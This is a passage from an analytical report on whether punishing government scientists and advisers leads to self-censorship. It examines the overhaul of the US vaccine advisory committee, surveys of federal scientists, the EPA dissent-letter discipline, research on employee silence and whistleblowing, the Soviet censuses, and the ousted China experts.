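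The official reasons for the dismissals were about who the members were. Kennedy's department pointed out that the Biden administration had appointed all 17, and said that their terms would have kept the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028 (HHS, 2025). Kennedy called the committee "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", and his newspaper article *HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (2025) gave conflicts of interest as the reason for replacing it. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that the department's statement did not detail a conflict for any sitting member. Calling the committee a "rubber stamp" also criticizes its past advice, so the removal was not purely about affiliation.

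Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. He said that each had committed to "demanding definitive safety and efficacy data" before making any new recommendation, according to Pharmacy Times' *Department of Health and Human Services Reconstitutes ACIP, Removing 17 Sitting Members* (2025). Scientists normally want good data, but the new members had made this commitment to the secretary before hearing any evidence as a committee, and he presented it as one of their merits.

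The advice changed within weeks. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, lists three votes that medical organisations later challenged in his court:

- In June 2025 the committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September it stopped recommending the COVID vaccine as routine, and left the choice to patients and their doctors.
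- In December it voted 8 to 3 to drop the universal recommendation of a hepatitis B dose at birth, leaving parents to decide if the mother had tested negative for the virus.

The three votes against the hepatitis B change show that some of Kennedy's appointees were willing to disagree. Kevin Ault, a former member, complained that the new committee had focused on one study and passed over dozens of others, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. If he is right, the advice got worse as well as changing direction, though Ault is not a neutral judge of his successors.

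Kennedy's department did not always wait for advice from the committee he had appointed. In January 2026 the CDC's acting head cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11. He relied on recommendations from the heads of three other agencies and on talks with officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark, and did not consult the committee.

### Courts and medical societies respond

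The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy put the new childhood vaccine schedule and the committee's votes on hold and blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees. Federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", and Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had traditionally taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates and a review by a steering committee, but Kennedy named his first group less than four months after taking office. The government replied that its appointees all held advanced degrees and had varied clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but not in vaccines.

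The judge's preliminary ruling concerned the replacements. He did not decide whether Kennedy had removed the original 17 members because of their views, and he did not reinstate them.

The committee then stopped meeting. At a hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer told an appeals court that the order had paralysed the committee, because a judge might also block any new appointee (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The government had not appealed against the rest of the order, including the parts on the childhood schedule and the votes. The court's chief judge, David Barron, doubted that Murphy had explained why he could block the 13 appointees at all.

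Meanwhile, vaccine decisions went unmade. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration had approved a flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stopped. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) reports that Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference that fall that nobody was addressing whether to give infants an extra early dose during the current measles outbreak.

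Medical societies filled part of the gap. The pediatrics academy published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025, and the same day Kennedy warned doctors and hospitals that recommendations at odds with the CDC's list would not protect them from lawsuits. His department later terminated federal grants to the academy. In January 2026 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington ordered the department to stop, finding that it had probably retaliated against the academy for its statements about vaccines and about medical care for transgender patients, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Barred From Ending Pediatric Group's Funding for Now* (2026). That finding of retaliation is stronger than any a court has made about the committee itself, and it concerns an outside organisation whose advice competed with the government's.

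The societies can recommend vaccines to pediatricians, but unlike the committee, they can't decide which ones the federal programme for poorer children will buy. Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, called their work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one", according to the IDSA Reporter account. At the same conference, another doctor, Demetre Daskalakis, advised clinicians to check anything on the CDC's website against other sources. Any parts of the website that are still sound therefore lose value too, as with the 1,000 dams.

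Kennedy also gave the committee a new charter in June 2026, which shifted its focus beyond vaccines to other ways of preventing disease. Critics said it weakened the requirement for vaccine expertise, while the department said the charter preserved the committee's "longstanding mission". When Kennedy began looking for new members for a second panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, in August, it had not met since 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). CIDRAP's *After revising charter, HHS seeks nominees for its National Vaccine Advisory Committee* reported that the panel's revised charter urged members to consider "alternatives" to vaccination, such as a healthy lifestyle.

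### One member, a whole panel or the body itself

The members who stayed on Nutt's council after his dismissal knew why he had lost the chair, so if fear changed anyone's advice, it would have been theirs. But members could also push back, and their resignations, along with the scientists' protest against the draft principles, put pressure on ministers that Nutt could not have applied alone.

Kennedy replaced every member of the vaccine committee, so the change in its recommendations reflects the selection of different people and is not evidence that frightened experts hold back. Replacing a panel also lets an official keep the panel's authority, because insurers and doctors are bound to the committee regardless of who sits on it. An official who wants a different answer therefore has more to gain from appointing new members than from leaving the committee empty.

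Abolishing a committee is more honest in one respect, since Nixon could not claim the support of a committee that no longer existed. But the harm from abolition is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody records the bad proposals that the missing panel would have caught.

In the first three disputes, the bureau published its tests, Nixon's advisers spoke out against his programmes, and Nutt's lecture reached the newspapers. A colleague watching any of these could have concluded that blunt advice was still safe as long as it stayed private. Advisers would then tell ministers as much as before, but legislators and the public less. In the fourth dispute, members of the vaccine committee can't keep their advice private, because they debate the evidence and vote in public.

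Astin is the only one of these experts who got his job back, and the circumstances favoured him. He alone was punished, his staff were still working in the laboratory, and any competent laboratory could repeat a battery test. His return showed his staff that a cabinet secretary could lose such a fight, but that winning took a national protest, which a junior chemist with an awkward result could not count on. The victory did not protect scientists elsewhere in the government. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets later that year, and this time the physicists' protests failed.

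The vaccine committee has not been restored in the same way. Murphy's order removed advice that the medical societies distrusted but did not replace it. The department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. The infectious disease specialists' society, one of the groups that sued, is urging qualified experts to apply, though applicants will know that the last full committee lost its seats in a single day.

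## What do government scientists report about political pressure and self-censorship?

An agency scientist who drops a finding from a memo leaves much less of a record than the officials who publicly emptied the vaccine committee and gave their reasons. The simplest way to learn how often this happens is to ask scientists. In two large American surveys, between a fifth and a quarter of the federal scientists who answered reported some self-censorship. But fewer than one in ten of the people invited answered, and the questions were mostly about sensitive topics and wording, not about what scientists told the officials they advise.

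### Three American surveys

The largest surveys come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against political interference in science. In early 2018, a year into Donald Trump's first term, it and Iowa State University surveyed scientists at 16 federal agencies. Twenty percent said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, "though I was not explicitly told to avoid them". Another 18% said they had been asked to leave the phrase out of their work, a figure that rose to 35% at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 47% at the National Park Service. The agencies' scientific integrity policies are meant to keep politics out of research, but only 42% of the scientists said they would report a breach and trusted their agency to treat them fairly if they did.

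Scientists' reports of political interference varied widely between agencies. Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*, found that 83% of surveyed scientists at the EPA thought political interests hindered their agency's ability to make decisions based on science, compared with 58% at the Interior Department's agencies, 42% at NOAA (the weather and oceans agency) and 32% at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Compared with earlier surveys, reports of political interference and a bad working environment had risen at the EPA and the Fish and Wildlife Service but not at the FDA or the CDC.

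All these scientists worked under the same president, so the differences must have a more local cause. Goldman and colleagues pointed to leadership. Several FDA scientists praised their commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, for taking an interest in the science, and the CDC had no politically appointed head at the time. Subject matter may also have contributed, since scientists who review new drugs rarely have to write about the climate.

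The Union of Concerned Scientists repeated the survey at six agencies in autumn 2022, under President Biden. *Getting Science Back on Track* reports that 23% of respondents had avoided politically contentious topics or terms without being told to, and 21% feared repercussions if they exercised their rights to advocacy and self-expression.

In the summer of 2025, several scientific societies emailed their members a survey about the effects of federal policy since Trump's return to office. The American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2025) found that 48% of respondents reported a chilling effect on free speech. That is about twice the level of self-censorship in the earlier surveys, but those surveys used a different question and had different respondents.

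| Survey | Emails sent | Replies used | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2018 | 63,248 | 4,211 | 6.7% | 20% avoided climate change as a topic or phrase |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2022 | 46,616 | 1,828 | 3.9% | 23% avoided contentious topics or terms |
| American Society of Naturalists, 2025 | 35,166 | 1,392 | About 4% | 48% reported a chilling effect on free speech |

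### Who answered, and what they meant

Of the more than 46,000 scientists invited to respond in 2022, 401 said they had censored themselves. The true share would be below 1% if nobody else had done so, and 97% if everyone who didn't answer the question had. Both extremes are implausible, but the replies alone don't show where the true share lies between them. Goldman and colleagues wrote that the 2018 results should not be considered representative.

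People with a grievance may be more willing to spend 20 minutes on a survey about political interference, which would push the figures up. The reputation of the sponsor, the Union of Concerned Scientists, could have the same effect. It had counted 206 "attacks on science" in Trump's first term and 19 in Obama's two terms, and scientists who found that tally unfair might well ignore the survey. However, university survey centres ran both surveys, and the group published results that did not fit a simple account blaming Trump, including the continued censorship under Biden.

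Fear of being identified could also lower the figures. The 2022 invitations carried unique identifiers and went to work email addresses, and the researchers had told the agencies about the survey in advance. In 2018 Iowa State deleted everything that could identify a respondent, but frightened scientists would have had to trust the university to do so.

Another weakness of the 2018 EPA figures is that the response rate is hard to interpret, because many of the people invited to take the survey were probably not scientists. The agency had taken its staff directory offline and did not answer a request for a staff list within six months, so the researchers used a copy of the directory that volunteers had saved in early 2017, which had no job titles. The survey did screen out anyone who said that none of their work involved science.

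The 20% would be hard to interpret even if every scientist answered honestly, because those who changed only their wording and those who withheld findings would agree with the same statement. An ecologist who writes "warmer winters" to avoid saying "climate change" may still have told her director everything he needs to know, but if she leaves out the warming altogether, she has withheld a finding. The question also didn't ask whether scientists had seen anyone punished, so the answers can't be used to distinguish a chilling effect from ordinary caution about a new boss's preferences.

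The 48% figure from the 2025 survey is even weaker evidence about advice to government. Only 9.2% of respondents, about 128 people, were current or recent federal workers, while 58% were academics. Even if all the federal workers reported a chilling effect, they would make up only about a fifth of those who did. Many of the other respondents depend on federal grants, and one complained of being unable to mention global change in grant proposals. That is a real restriction on scientists, but it affects their requests for funding rather than their advice to government. One advantage of this survey over the others is that it reached some federal workers who had resigned or lost their jobs.

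A larger official survey would help. The Office of Personnel Management surveys federal employees every year about their jobs and their leaders, though not specifically about scientific integrity. In July 2026 its director, Scott Kupor, proposed to stop running that survey and leave it to individual agencies, Government Executive reported. Agencies would then be asking employees about leaders those employees may fear.

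### Does candor recover when the pressure eases?

A change of government offers a rough test of whether scientists speak more freely when political pressure eases. Morale at the EPA improved between 2018 and 2022. The share of its scientists who said political interests hindered science-based decisions fell from 83% to 48%, and the share who thought their office had become more effective over the previous two years rose from 5% to 51%. In 2022, 63% felt able to voice concerns about the agency's work without fear of retaliation.

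Reports of censorship barely moved. In both years the Union of Concerned Scientists asked whether anyone had told the scientists to omit politically contentious words from their work:

| Agency | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | 30% | 36% |
| EPA | 37% | 31% |
| FDA | 14% | 25% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 29% | 25% |
| NOAA | 16% | 21% |
| Agriculture Department | 23% | 15% |

The figure rose at three agencies and fell at three. So few scientists replied that some of these changes could be due to chance, but they don't show a general recovery. Different words may have become contentious when the administration changed. At the CDC, where the figure was highest in 2022, one scientist complained that the Biden White House was interfering in how the agency explained its decisions on COVID and monkeypox.

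Self-censorship is harder to compare, because the 2018 question covered only climate change, while the 2022 question covered any contentious topic. The rise from 20% to 23% therefore doesn't show whether scientists became more or less guarded.

The scientists answering the survey had also changed. The EPA lost an average of about 219 scientists a year between 2016 and 2020, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. If the unhappiest left and newcomers replaced them, the average score could improve even if no scientist had become more willing to speak openly. Some who stayed expected the pressure to return. One at the Fish and Wildlife Service described a "constant fear that it can all be demolished again", which is a reason to stay cautious even under a friendly government.

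Canada offers a second comparison, with a clearer change in the rules. Under Prime Minister Stephen Harper, federal scientists generally needed approval before talking to reporters. Their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, surveyed them in 2013, and about 4,000 replied, roughly a quarter of those invited. Of those who replied, 90% said they could not speak freely to the media about their work. A new government relaxed the restrictions in late 2015, but in a 2017 survey by the union, 53% still said they could not speak freely.

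A drop of 37 points is large, and the union's higher response rate makes it more believable than the American figures. The union had a reason to make the old rules look bad because it had campaigned against them, but it had less reason to report that so many members still felt silenced after it had won. A government can change a rule quickly, but the managers who enforced it may keep their jobs and habits for years. However, the Canadian question was about journalists, and a scientist who would never call a reporter may still be frank with a minister.

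### Hurricane Dorian

None of these surveys compares what scientists said with what they believed. In September 2019, a dispute over a hurricane made that comparison possible because the forecasts were public.

On 1 September President Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit several states, including Alabama, harder than expected. About 20 minutes later the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that the storm would not affect the state. On 4 September Trump displayed an official forecast map on which someone had used a black marker to extend the storm's possible path into Alabama.

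On 6 September NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities in the forecasts. The forecasters were trying to tell worried residents whether to prepare for a hurricane, and they were right. Their tweet was open to a pedantic objection, because some forecasts had given a small chance of strong winds in part of Alabama. The New York Times reported that Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary, had threatened to fire senior NOAA officials over the contradiction, which his department denied.

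The forecasters kept their jobs, and Louis Uccellini, the director of the weather service, publicly praised the Birmingham office. Craig McLean, NOAA's acting chief scientist, told staff that the intervention looked political and that he would examine whether it broke the agency's scientific integrity policy. In 2020 a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration found that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, and a senior communications official had violated that policy. Trump nominated Jacobs to run the agency in 2025.

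In this case the public received the honest advice before the pressure began. The harm, if any, would appear in the next awkward forecast, when an office might wait for headquarters before correcting a politician or give a percentage instead of a flat "no". Weather offices publish thousands of dated statements, so a researcher could compare how quickly and plainly they corrected false rumours before and after September 2019. Surveys taken before and after the dispute can't replace that comparison. The share of NOAA scientists reporting instructions to omit contentious words rose from 16% to 21%, but many of them had nothing to do with hurricanes.

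### The EPA's declaration of dissent

The penalties at the EPA in 2025 were much harsher. On 30 June, nearly 300 people signed a "Declaration of Dissent" addressed to the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin. They accused the administration of "recklessly undermining" the EPA's mission and promoting a "culture of fear", according to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025). Some of their complaints were technical dissent, such as the charge that leaders disregarded scientific expertise. Others concerned budgets, deregulation and programmes for poor and minority communities, which are largely political choices. The signers said they were acting in a personal capacity, so this was not duty speech either.

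Emails released under the Freedom of Information Act show that by the next day an official had colour-coded 215 names from the letter and identified 160 as current employees (Bogardus, 2025, *Inside EPA's hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter*). The group that had helped organise the letter took the names off its website, but officials recovered them from an internet archive. Michael Molina, a senior political appointee, wrote that he had "screen shots of every name" on his phone.

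On 1 July Justina Fugh, the head of the EPA's ethics office, wrote that the signers were "simply exercising their first amendment rights" (their constitutional right to free speech) (Bogardus 2026, *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'*). The next day Nate Nichols, an employment lawyer at the agency, advised against any action that might look retaliatory or have "a chilling effect" on other staff. His advice reached several political appointees that night (Bogardus 2026, *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning*).

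On 3 July the EPA put the signers on leave. It announced that there were 139 of them (Bogardus and Bravender, 2025, *EPA puts 139 employees on leave who criticized administration*), but an internal summary gave 145. Officials then searched the signers' computers and email accounts and ordered them to say whether they had used government equipment to sign. One signer told a reporter that the two-month investigation had found no such use in their case, and that the agency accused them of "conduct unbecoming" instead (GBH, 2025, *EPA employees disciplined for signing letter criticizing agency's focus on deregulation*).

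By the autumn the agency had cleared some of the signers, reprimanded others, suspended many for two weeks without pay and dismissed a few. Sources differ on the exact numbers. The largest EPA union counted 15 dismissals (nine career employees and six on probation) in its 2026 tally, while Senator Van Hollen's office gave the number as 20 in a letter (2026). The union first reported about 100 suspensions, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025), but listed "over 50" in its later tally.

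### The agency's reasons

The EPA gave the letter as its reason for punishing the signers, but it disputes that signing it was legitimate for an employee.

Zeldin said the letter was "riddled with misinformation" and that employees had signed it with their official titles. He announced a "zero tolerance" policy for staff "unlawfully undermining, sabotaging, and undercutting" the administration's agenda. This went further than the standard Kupor later set for federal employees, because the agency did not accuse the signers of refusing any work.

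The agency gave a narrower reason for dismissing some career employees. According to a termination notice quoted by Government Executive, they held "public-facing" jobs that required "alignment with the agency's communication strategies". An agency can reasonably expect its press officer not to attack it publicly, but those dismissed included an epidemiologist and a biologist. Applying the rule to them is hard to explain unless the agency also wants their public statements about health to follow its communication strategy.

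Robert Moffit, a former assistant director of the Office of Personnel Management, defended the firings in Lucas (2026), *Deep State Strikes, as EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue*. He argued that the president sets policy for the executive branch and that employees who can't carry it out should resign. That argument would justify removing someone who obstructed a policy, but it doesn't obviously apply to staff who criticised a policy on their own time and kept doing their jobs.

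The EPA's press office has played down Nichols's email as preliminary advice about the risk of being sued, not about whether the agency would lose. Zeldin told Congress in April 2026 that he had acted "on the advice of counsel", according to a letter from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026), who asked him to produce that advice. He may have received other, unreleased advice.

Other agencies treated signers of similar letters very differently. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) reports that nobody at NASA or the National Science Foundation faced discipline for signing one. The National Institutes of Health put one person on paid leave for about six months, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months before letting them return to work. PEER is an advocacy group that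 represents six of the dismissed EPA employees, so it has an interest in making the EPA look extreme. If its account is right, a federal scientist's risk depended heavily on which agency employed them, much as answers to the 2018 survey varied by agency.

### The lawsuits

Those six employees, who had each served for one to four decades, appealed in December 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' complaints. They argued that the agency had violated their right to free speech and punished them far more harshly than others who signed the same letter. PEER said in May 2026 that the board was still considering the case.

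Probationary employees, who have not served long enough to gain full job protection, could not appeal to the board. On 30 June 2026, a year after the letter, lawyers announced that seven of them were suing in federal courts in Washington and Illinois. They say the agency targeted them because they had fewer protections, not for any wrongdoing (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*).

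Some evidence supports this. In early September 2025, the union counted nine probationary employees already dismissed, while six others had only received notices of removal. More than 30 signers escaped discipline because they were union representatives, whom the law protects when they speak for employees. But the EPA also dismissed career staff with decades of service, so it was not choosing only easy targets. The best test would be to compare the dismissal rate for probationary signers with the rate for everyone else. That requires knowing how many of the roughly 140 people on leave were on probation, and neither side appears to have published that number.

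If the claim is true, colleagues would learn that the risk of dissent depends less on what they say than on how easily the agency can fire them. The newest scientists would then be the most cautious, along with those whose jobs have since become at-will.

Elin Warn Betanzo, who helped expose the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, sat on the National Drinking Water Advisory Council but was not an EPA employee. The agency removed her from the council after she signed the declaration, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Fired drinking water adviser files suit against EPA* (2026), a source openly hostile to the administration. In CSLDF's *Betanzo v. EPA Complaint* (2026), filed on 22 June, she asks the court to end the zero-tolerance policy and to make the EPA publicise the reversal within the agency. The second request addresses the chilling effect more directly, because reinstating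 one adviser would not reassure colleagues who never heard about it.

In September 2026 the employees' union also sued, claiming that the EPA cancelled its union contract partly to make it easier to discipline the signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). The cancellation came under an executive order that covered many other agencies, so the government has an obvious alternative explanation.

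### Speaking despite the risk

The declaration's signers complained of a "culture of fear", which is evidence that employees were afraid, but well over a hundred of them were willing to put their names to the complaint. Mike Pasqua, a union steward, emailed it to Zeldin. Looking only at the signers or only at those who stayed silent would give an incomplete picture. Of the thousands of EPA employees who didn't sign, some disagreed with the letter, some were afraid, and others probably never saw it.

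NASA employees sent their letter three weeks after the EPA letter, and 54% of its signers were anonymous. EPA officials found 215 names on the EPA letter, which had between 270 and 300 signers, so only about 20% to 28% of them were anonymous. They had signed before anyone was suspended. The difference is what one would expect if the suspensions frightened people at NASA, but the two workforces faced different pressures, and people were still adding their names to the EPA letter after officials began counting.

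EPA employees still spoke to Bogardus about the investigation after the suspensions, but did so anonymously. One summed up the message to federal workers as "Agree with us, or we are coming for you." Their remarks show that some staff expected to be punished for dissent and hid their names as a result, but not how candid they were in their risk assessments. We can't infer that from who signed the declaration either, since a toxicologist could refuse to sign and still send her director blunt memos, or sign and later soften them.

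## How strong is the evidence that punishment causes the silence?

A toxicologist who softens her memos after the EPA suspends her colleagues may fear the same treatment, may have always disliked contradicting her director, or may have become less sure of her data. To show that the suspensions caused the change, a researcher would have to compare her with similar people who saw no one punished.

A few studies come close to this kind of comparison. The best show that employees report more hazards when losing their job would cost them less. None measures whether experts give a government less honest technical advice after a colleague loses a post.

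### Disliking the messenger

People who bring bad news have reason to expect a poor reception, even when the news isn't their fault. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this. In the first, as described in *The Psychologist*, participants could win an extra $2 if a research assistant drew the right kind of number, odd or even, from a hat. The assistant passed the number to a colleague, who read it out. Participants rated colleagues who announced a loss as relatively unlikeable, even though the colleague had no control over the draw.

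Participants did not show the same dislike for bystanders as for messengers, so a general bad mood does not fully explain the effect. It also differed from the dislike people feel when they receive information they disagree with. Participants disliked messengers more when the bad news was unexpected, and those who disliked them tended to think they had malevolent motives. Learning that a messenger meant well reduced the dislike.

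A warning about a rocket the night before its launch is bad and unexpected, so these results help explain why an official might want to punish the engineer who gives it. John and colleagues controlled who heard bad news, so their work is good evidence that bad news causes dislike of the messenger. But an official can dislike an adviser without punishing her, and they didn't measure whether messengers became less willing to deliver bad news again.

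### Employees' own explanations

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time business courses. Thirty-four recalled feeling unable, at least once, to raise an important concern with their bosses. Twelve of the 40 mentioned fear of being labelled a "troublemaker" or something similar, 11 mentioned damage to relationships, 10 thought speaking up was futile, and nine feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. Most gave more than one reason.

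These reasons overlap. Interviewees expected that a "troublemaker" would lose colleagues' trust, then their cooperation, and eventually the ability to do the job well. So a boss who wants to punish a dissenter may only need to call them a troublemaker.

Some interviewees had learned to keep quiet by watching others. One woman at a financial firm knew that when a colleague had raised the same matter, the boss had replied, "you got what you deserved." She concluded that speaking up would get her nowhere and make people think badly of her, so the chilling effect came from perceived futility as well as perceived risk.

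Interviewees who felt free to raise only some subjects could mostly discuss their own tasks and projects, but not wider problems in the organisation. That is mildly encouraging for technical advice. But one man at a non-profit said staff generally didn't tell project directors about "holes in the research process".

The interviews can't show how much of the silence punishment caused, because Milliken and colleagues had no comparison group and relied on people's explanations of their own past behaviour. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, measured five of employees' taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In surveys, these beliefs helped predict who stayed silent, even after the researchers accounted for other factors. But employees may have formed these beliefs without seeing anyone punished.

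In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson described interviews in which more than 230 employees of a multinational technology company talked about times when they had or hadn't spoken up. They had withheld ideas for improvements as well as bad news. Managers have little reason to punish a useful suggestion, so some of this silence looks more like habit than a response to punishment. A researcher who attributed all the silence in an agency to retaliation would therefore overstate the effect of punishment.

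It is unclear how easily people's beliefs about speaking up change. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, found that prompts meant to evoke fear did not shift these beliefs, and in one test the beliefs did not predict who spoke. But a prompt in a laboratory is much weaker than a colleague's dismissal. Other researchers, whose advice appeared in the business magazine *CFO*, found that company policies can increase employees' fear of retaliation by describing the banned forms of it too vividly. A real case of retaliation probably can too.

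### When losing a job costs less

The strongest test of whether fear causes silence comes from unemployment insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in these benefits, which make dismissal less costly for a worker without changing how dangerous her workplace is. If fear of dismissal keeps workers quiet, they should complain more after benefits rise.

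The regulator received more safety complaints from workers, found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. A general change in the economy or in attitudes to safety would not obviously produce this pattern.

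The study changed the cost of a penalty, whereas a colleague's dismissal mainly changes how likely a penalty seems. Suppose a worker sees a 10% chance that her employer will dismiss her for complaining, and dismissal would cost her $20,000. The expected cost of complaining is $2,000:

expected cost = chance of dismissal × loss from dismissal = 0.10 × $20,000

If higher benefits reduce her loss to $15,000, the expected cost falls to $1,500. If benefits stay the same but her employer dismisses a colleague for complaining, she might raise her estimate of the risk to 20%, and the expected cost becomes $4,000. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested the first kind of change. Their result makes it more plausible that the second kind also has an effect, but that would still need to be tested.

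The workers were also reporting hazards to an outside regulator. A government toxicologist who thinks a limit is too lax usually tells her own director, and often nobody has broken a rule. If she lost her job, unemployment benefits would replace some of her pay, but they would not restore a security clearance or a scientific reputation.

Changes in the law offer a second test. Under at-will employment, American firms could traditionally dismiss a worker for reporting a hazard. From the 1970s, courts in many states forbade dismissals that violated public policy, including those for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. The number of states with this exception to at-will employment rose from one, California, in 1970 to 42 by 1990.

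*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared changes in injury rates in states that adopted the exception with changes over the same period in states that hadn't. Adoption reduced injuries and illnesses by 11–13%, starting the following year. Because the study measured injuries rather than complaints, it shows that fewer people got hurt, but not how much more workers said. The exception protected both whistleblowing and injured workers' compensation claims, so firms may have improved safety mainly because they expected to pay more claims.

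Potential whistleblowers respond to rewards too. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue a firm for defrauding the US government and keep part of the money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that court decisions that raised the potential rewards led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them. People who report fraud seem to consider gains as well as losses, which supports the reasoning behind the study of unemployment benefits. But an adviser who gives a minister unwelcome news usually has no such reward to weigh against the risk.

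*The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examines tips to the workplace safety regulator after it issues press releases. Employees who see a press release can learn that they can report a problem, become convinced that the regulator will act, and become less afraid of their employer. A change in the number of tips would therefore be harder to attribute to fear than a change that followed a rise in unemployment benefits.

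### Two Soviet censuses

The Soviet Union counted its population in 1937, executed or arrested many of its statisticians, and counted again in 1939. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison of official information before and after a punishment.

According to the demographer Mark Tolts's *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (2001), Stalin announced in January 1934 that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. Statisticians estimated that it was about 160.5 million and had fallen during the previous year's famine. Mikhail Kurman, who worked at the statistical agency, recalled Stalin telling its head that he, Stalin, knew which figure to give.

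The 1937 census counted only 162.0 million people. The official report, translated in Korolev Perevody's *Report on the Census*, called the running population totals "steeply inflated" and blamed badly organised birth and death registration offices. The authorities suppressed the results. In September, Pravda published a government statement alleging "crude violations of the principles of statistical science" in the census, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Lost Census*. Between 1937 and 1939, the regime executed three successive heads of the statistical agency.

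The new organisers counted about 167.6 million people in 1939 but published a total of 170.6 million. Tolts explains the difference in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*. The organisers added people from forms meant for checking the count, probably often without justification, then raised the total by 1% for a supposed undercount. They also assigned about 759,000 people's forms to Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Specialists believe these people were prisoners held in Russia. The reassignment hid population losses in both republics and accounted for 6.1% of Kazakhstan's official total.

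| | 1937 census | 1939 census |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people counted | 162.0 million | About 167.6 million |
| What officials published | Nothing | 170.6 million |
| Corrections later demographers proposed | Up 0.4–0.5% | Down 1.0–1.7% |

Stalin had announced his false figure before both counts, so a wish to please him can't by itself explain why only the second group of statisticians inflated the total. The demographer Andrei Volkov, whom Tolts quotes, attributed the inflation to fear. He wrote that the new chiefs exaggerated the result "knowing that they would be in trouble", to reach the number Stalin had announced at a party congress.

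Other things had also changed between the censuses. The executions had removed the people who ran the first one, and political leaders strictly controlled the instructions for the second. The new chiefs may have been frightened, chosen for their obedience, or following orders, and the totals don't show which. The false total was meant to deceive others and may not have misled Stalin himself. He had announced about 170 million before the results were in, and the organisers had to get the final total approved by the country's top authorities.

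In 1953 an émigré economist argued that falsifying a census was so complicated and risky that even the Soviet statistical agency must have avoided it. Most specialists agreed until the archives opened and showed that the agency had done it. If experts could miss a deliberate fraud of this size for decades, historians could easily miss smaller distortions, such as a toxicologist softening a memo.

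Soviet statisticians kept adjusting their results to suit leaders long after Stalin's death. In 1967 Leonid Brezhnev said that life expectancy had reached 70 years. It then fell to about 69.3 or 69.4 in the tables for the usual two-year periods. The statistical agency instead published a figure of 70 for an unusual one-year period, and later a four-year figure of 69.50, which still rounded to 70. Tolts attributes this to "obliging managers". They may have remembered the punishments of the 1930s, but censorship and ordinary ambition could also explain their behavior.

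The Soviet censuses make it more plausible that punishment can corrupt official figures, but they provide little evidence of how much a suspension or a lost panel seat would do so in a democracy. Officials in a democracy can't execute a statistician, and reporters and university researchers can challenge a false total. Even in the Soviet case, Time reported in 1939 that there were doubts abroad about the size of the population after the first results and the people who had prepared them disappeared.

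### The China experts and Vietnam

Some American diplomats faced penalties closer to those that advisers face today. During the Second World War, John Service and John Paton Davies reported from China that the Nationalist government was weak and the Communists were strong. After the Communists won in 1949, politicians accused diplomats like them of helping the Communists, and the State Department forced several out.

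James Thomson worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House in the 1960s. In a 1968 essay on how the United States got into the Vietnam War, he argued that punishment had deprived the State Department's Far Eastern bureau of its best China experts. He also thought the officers who remained were less candid about the strength of the Communists in Vietnam and the weakness of the government there because they remembered what had happened to colleagues who reported frankly. His account therefore includes both a selection effect and a chilling effect.

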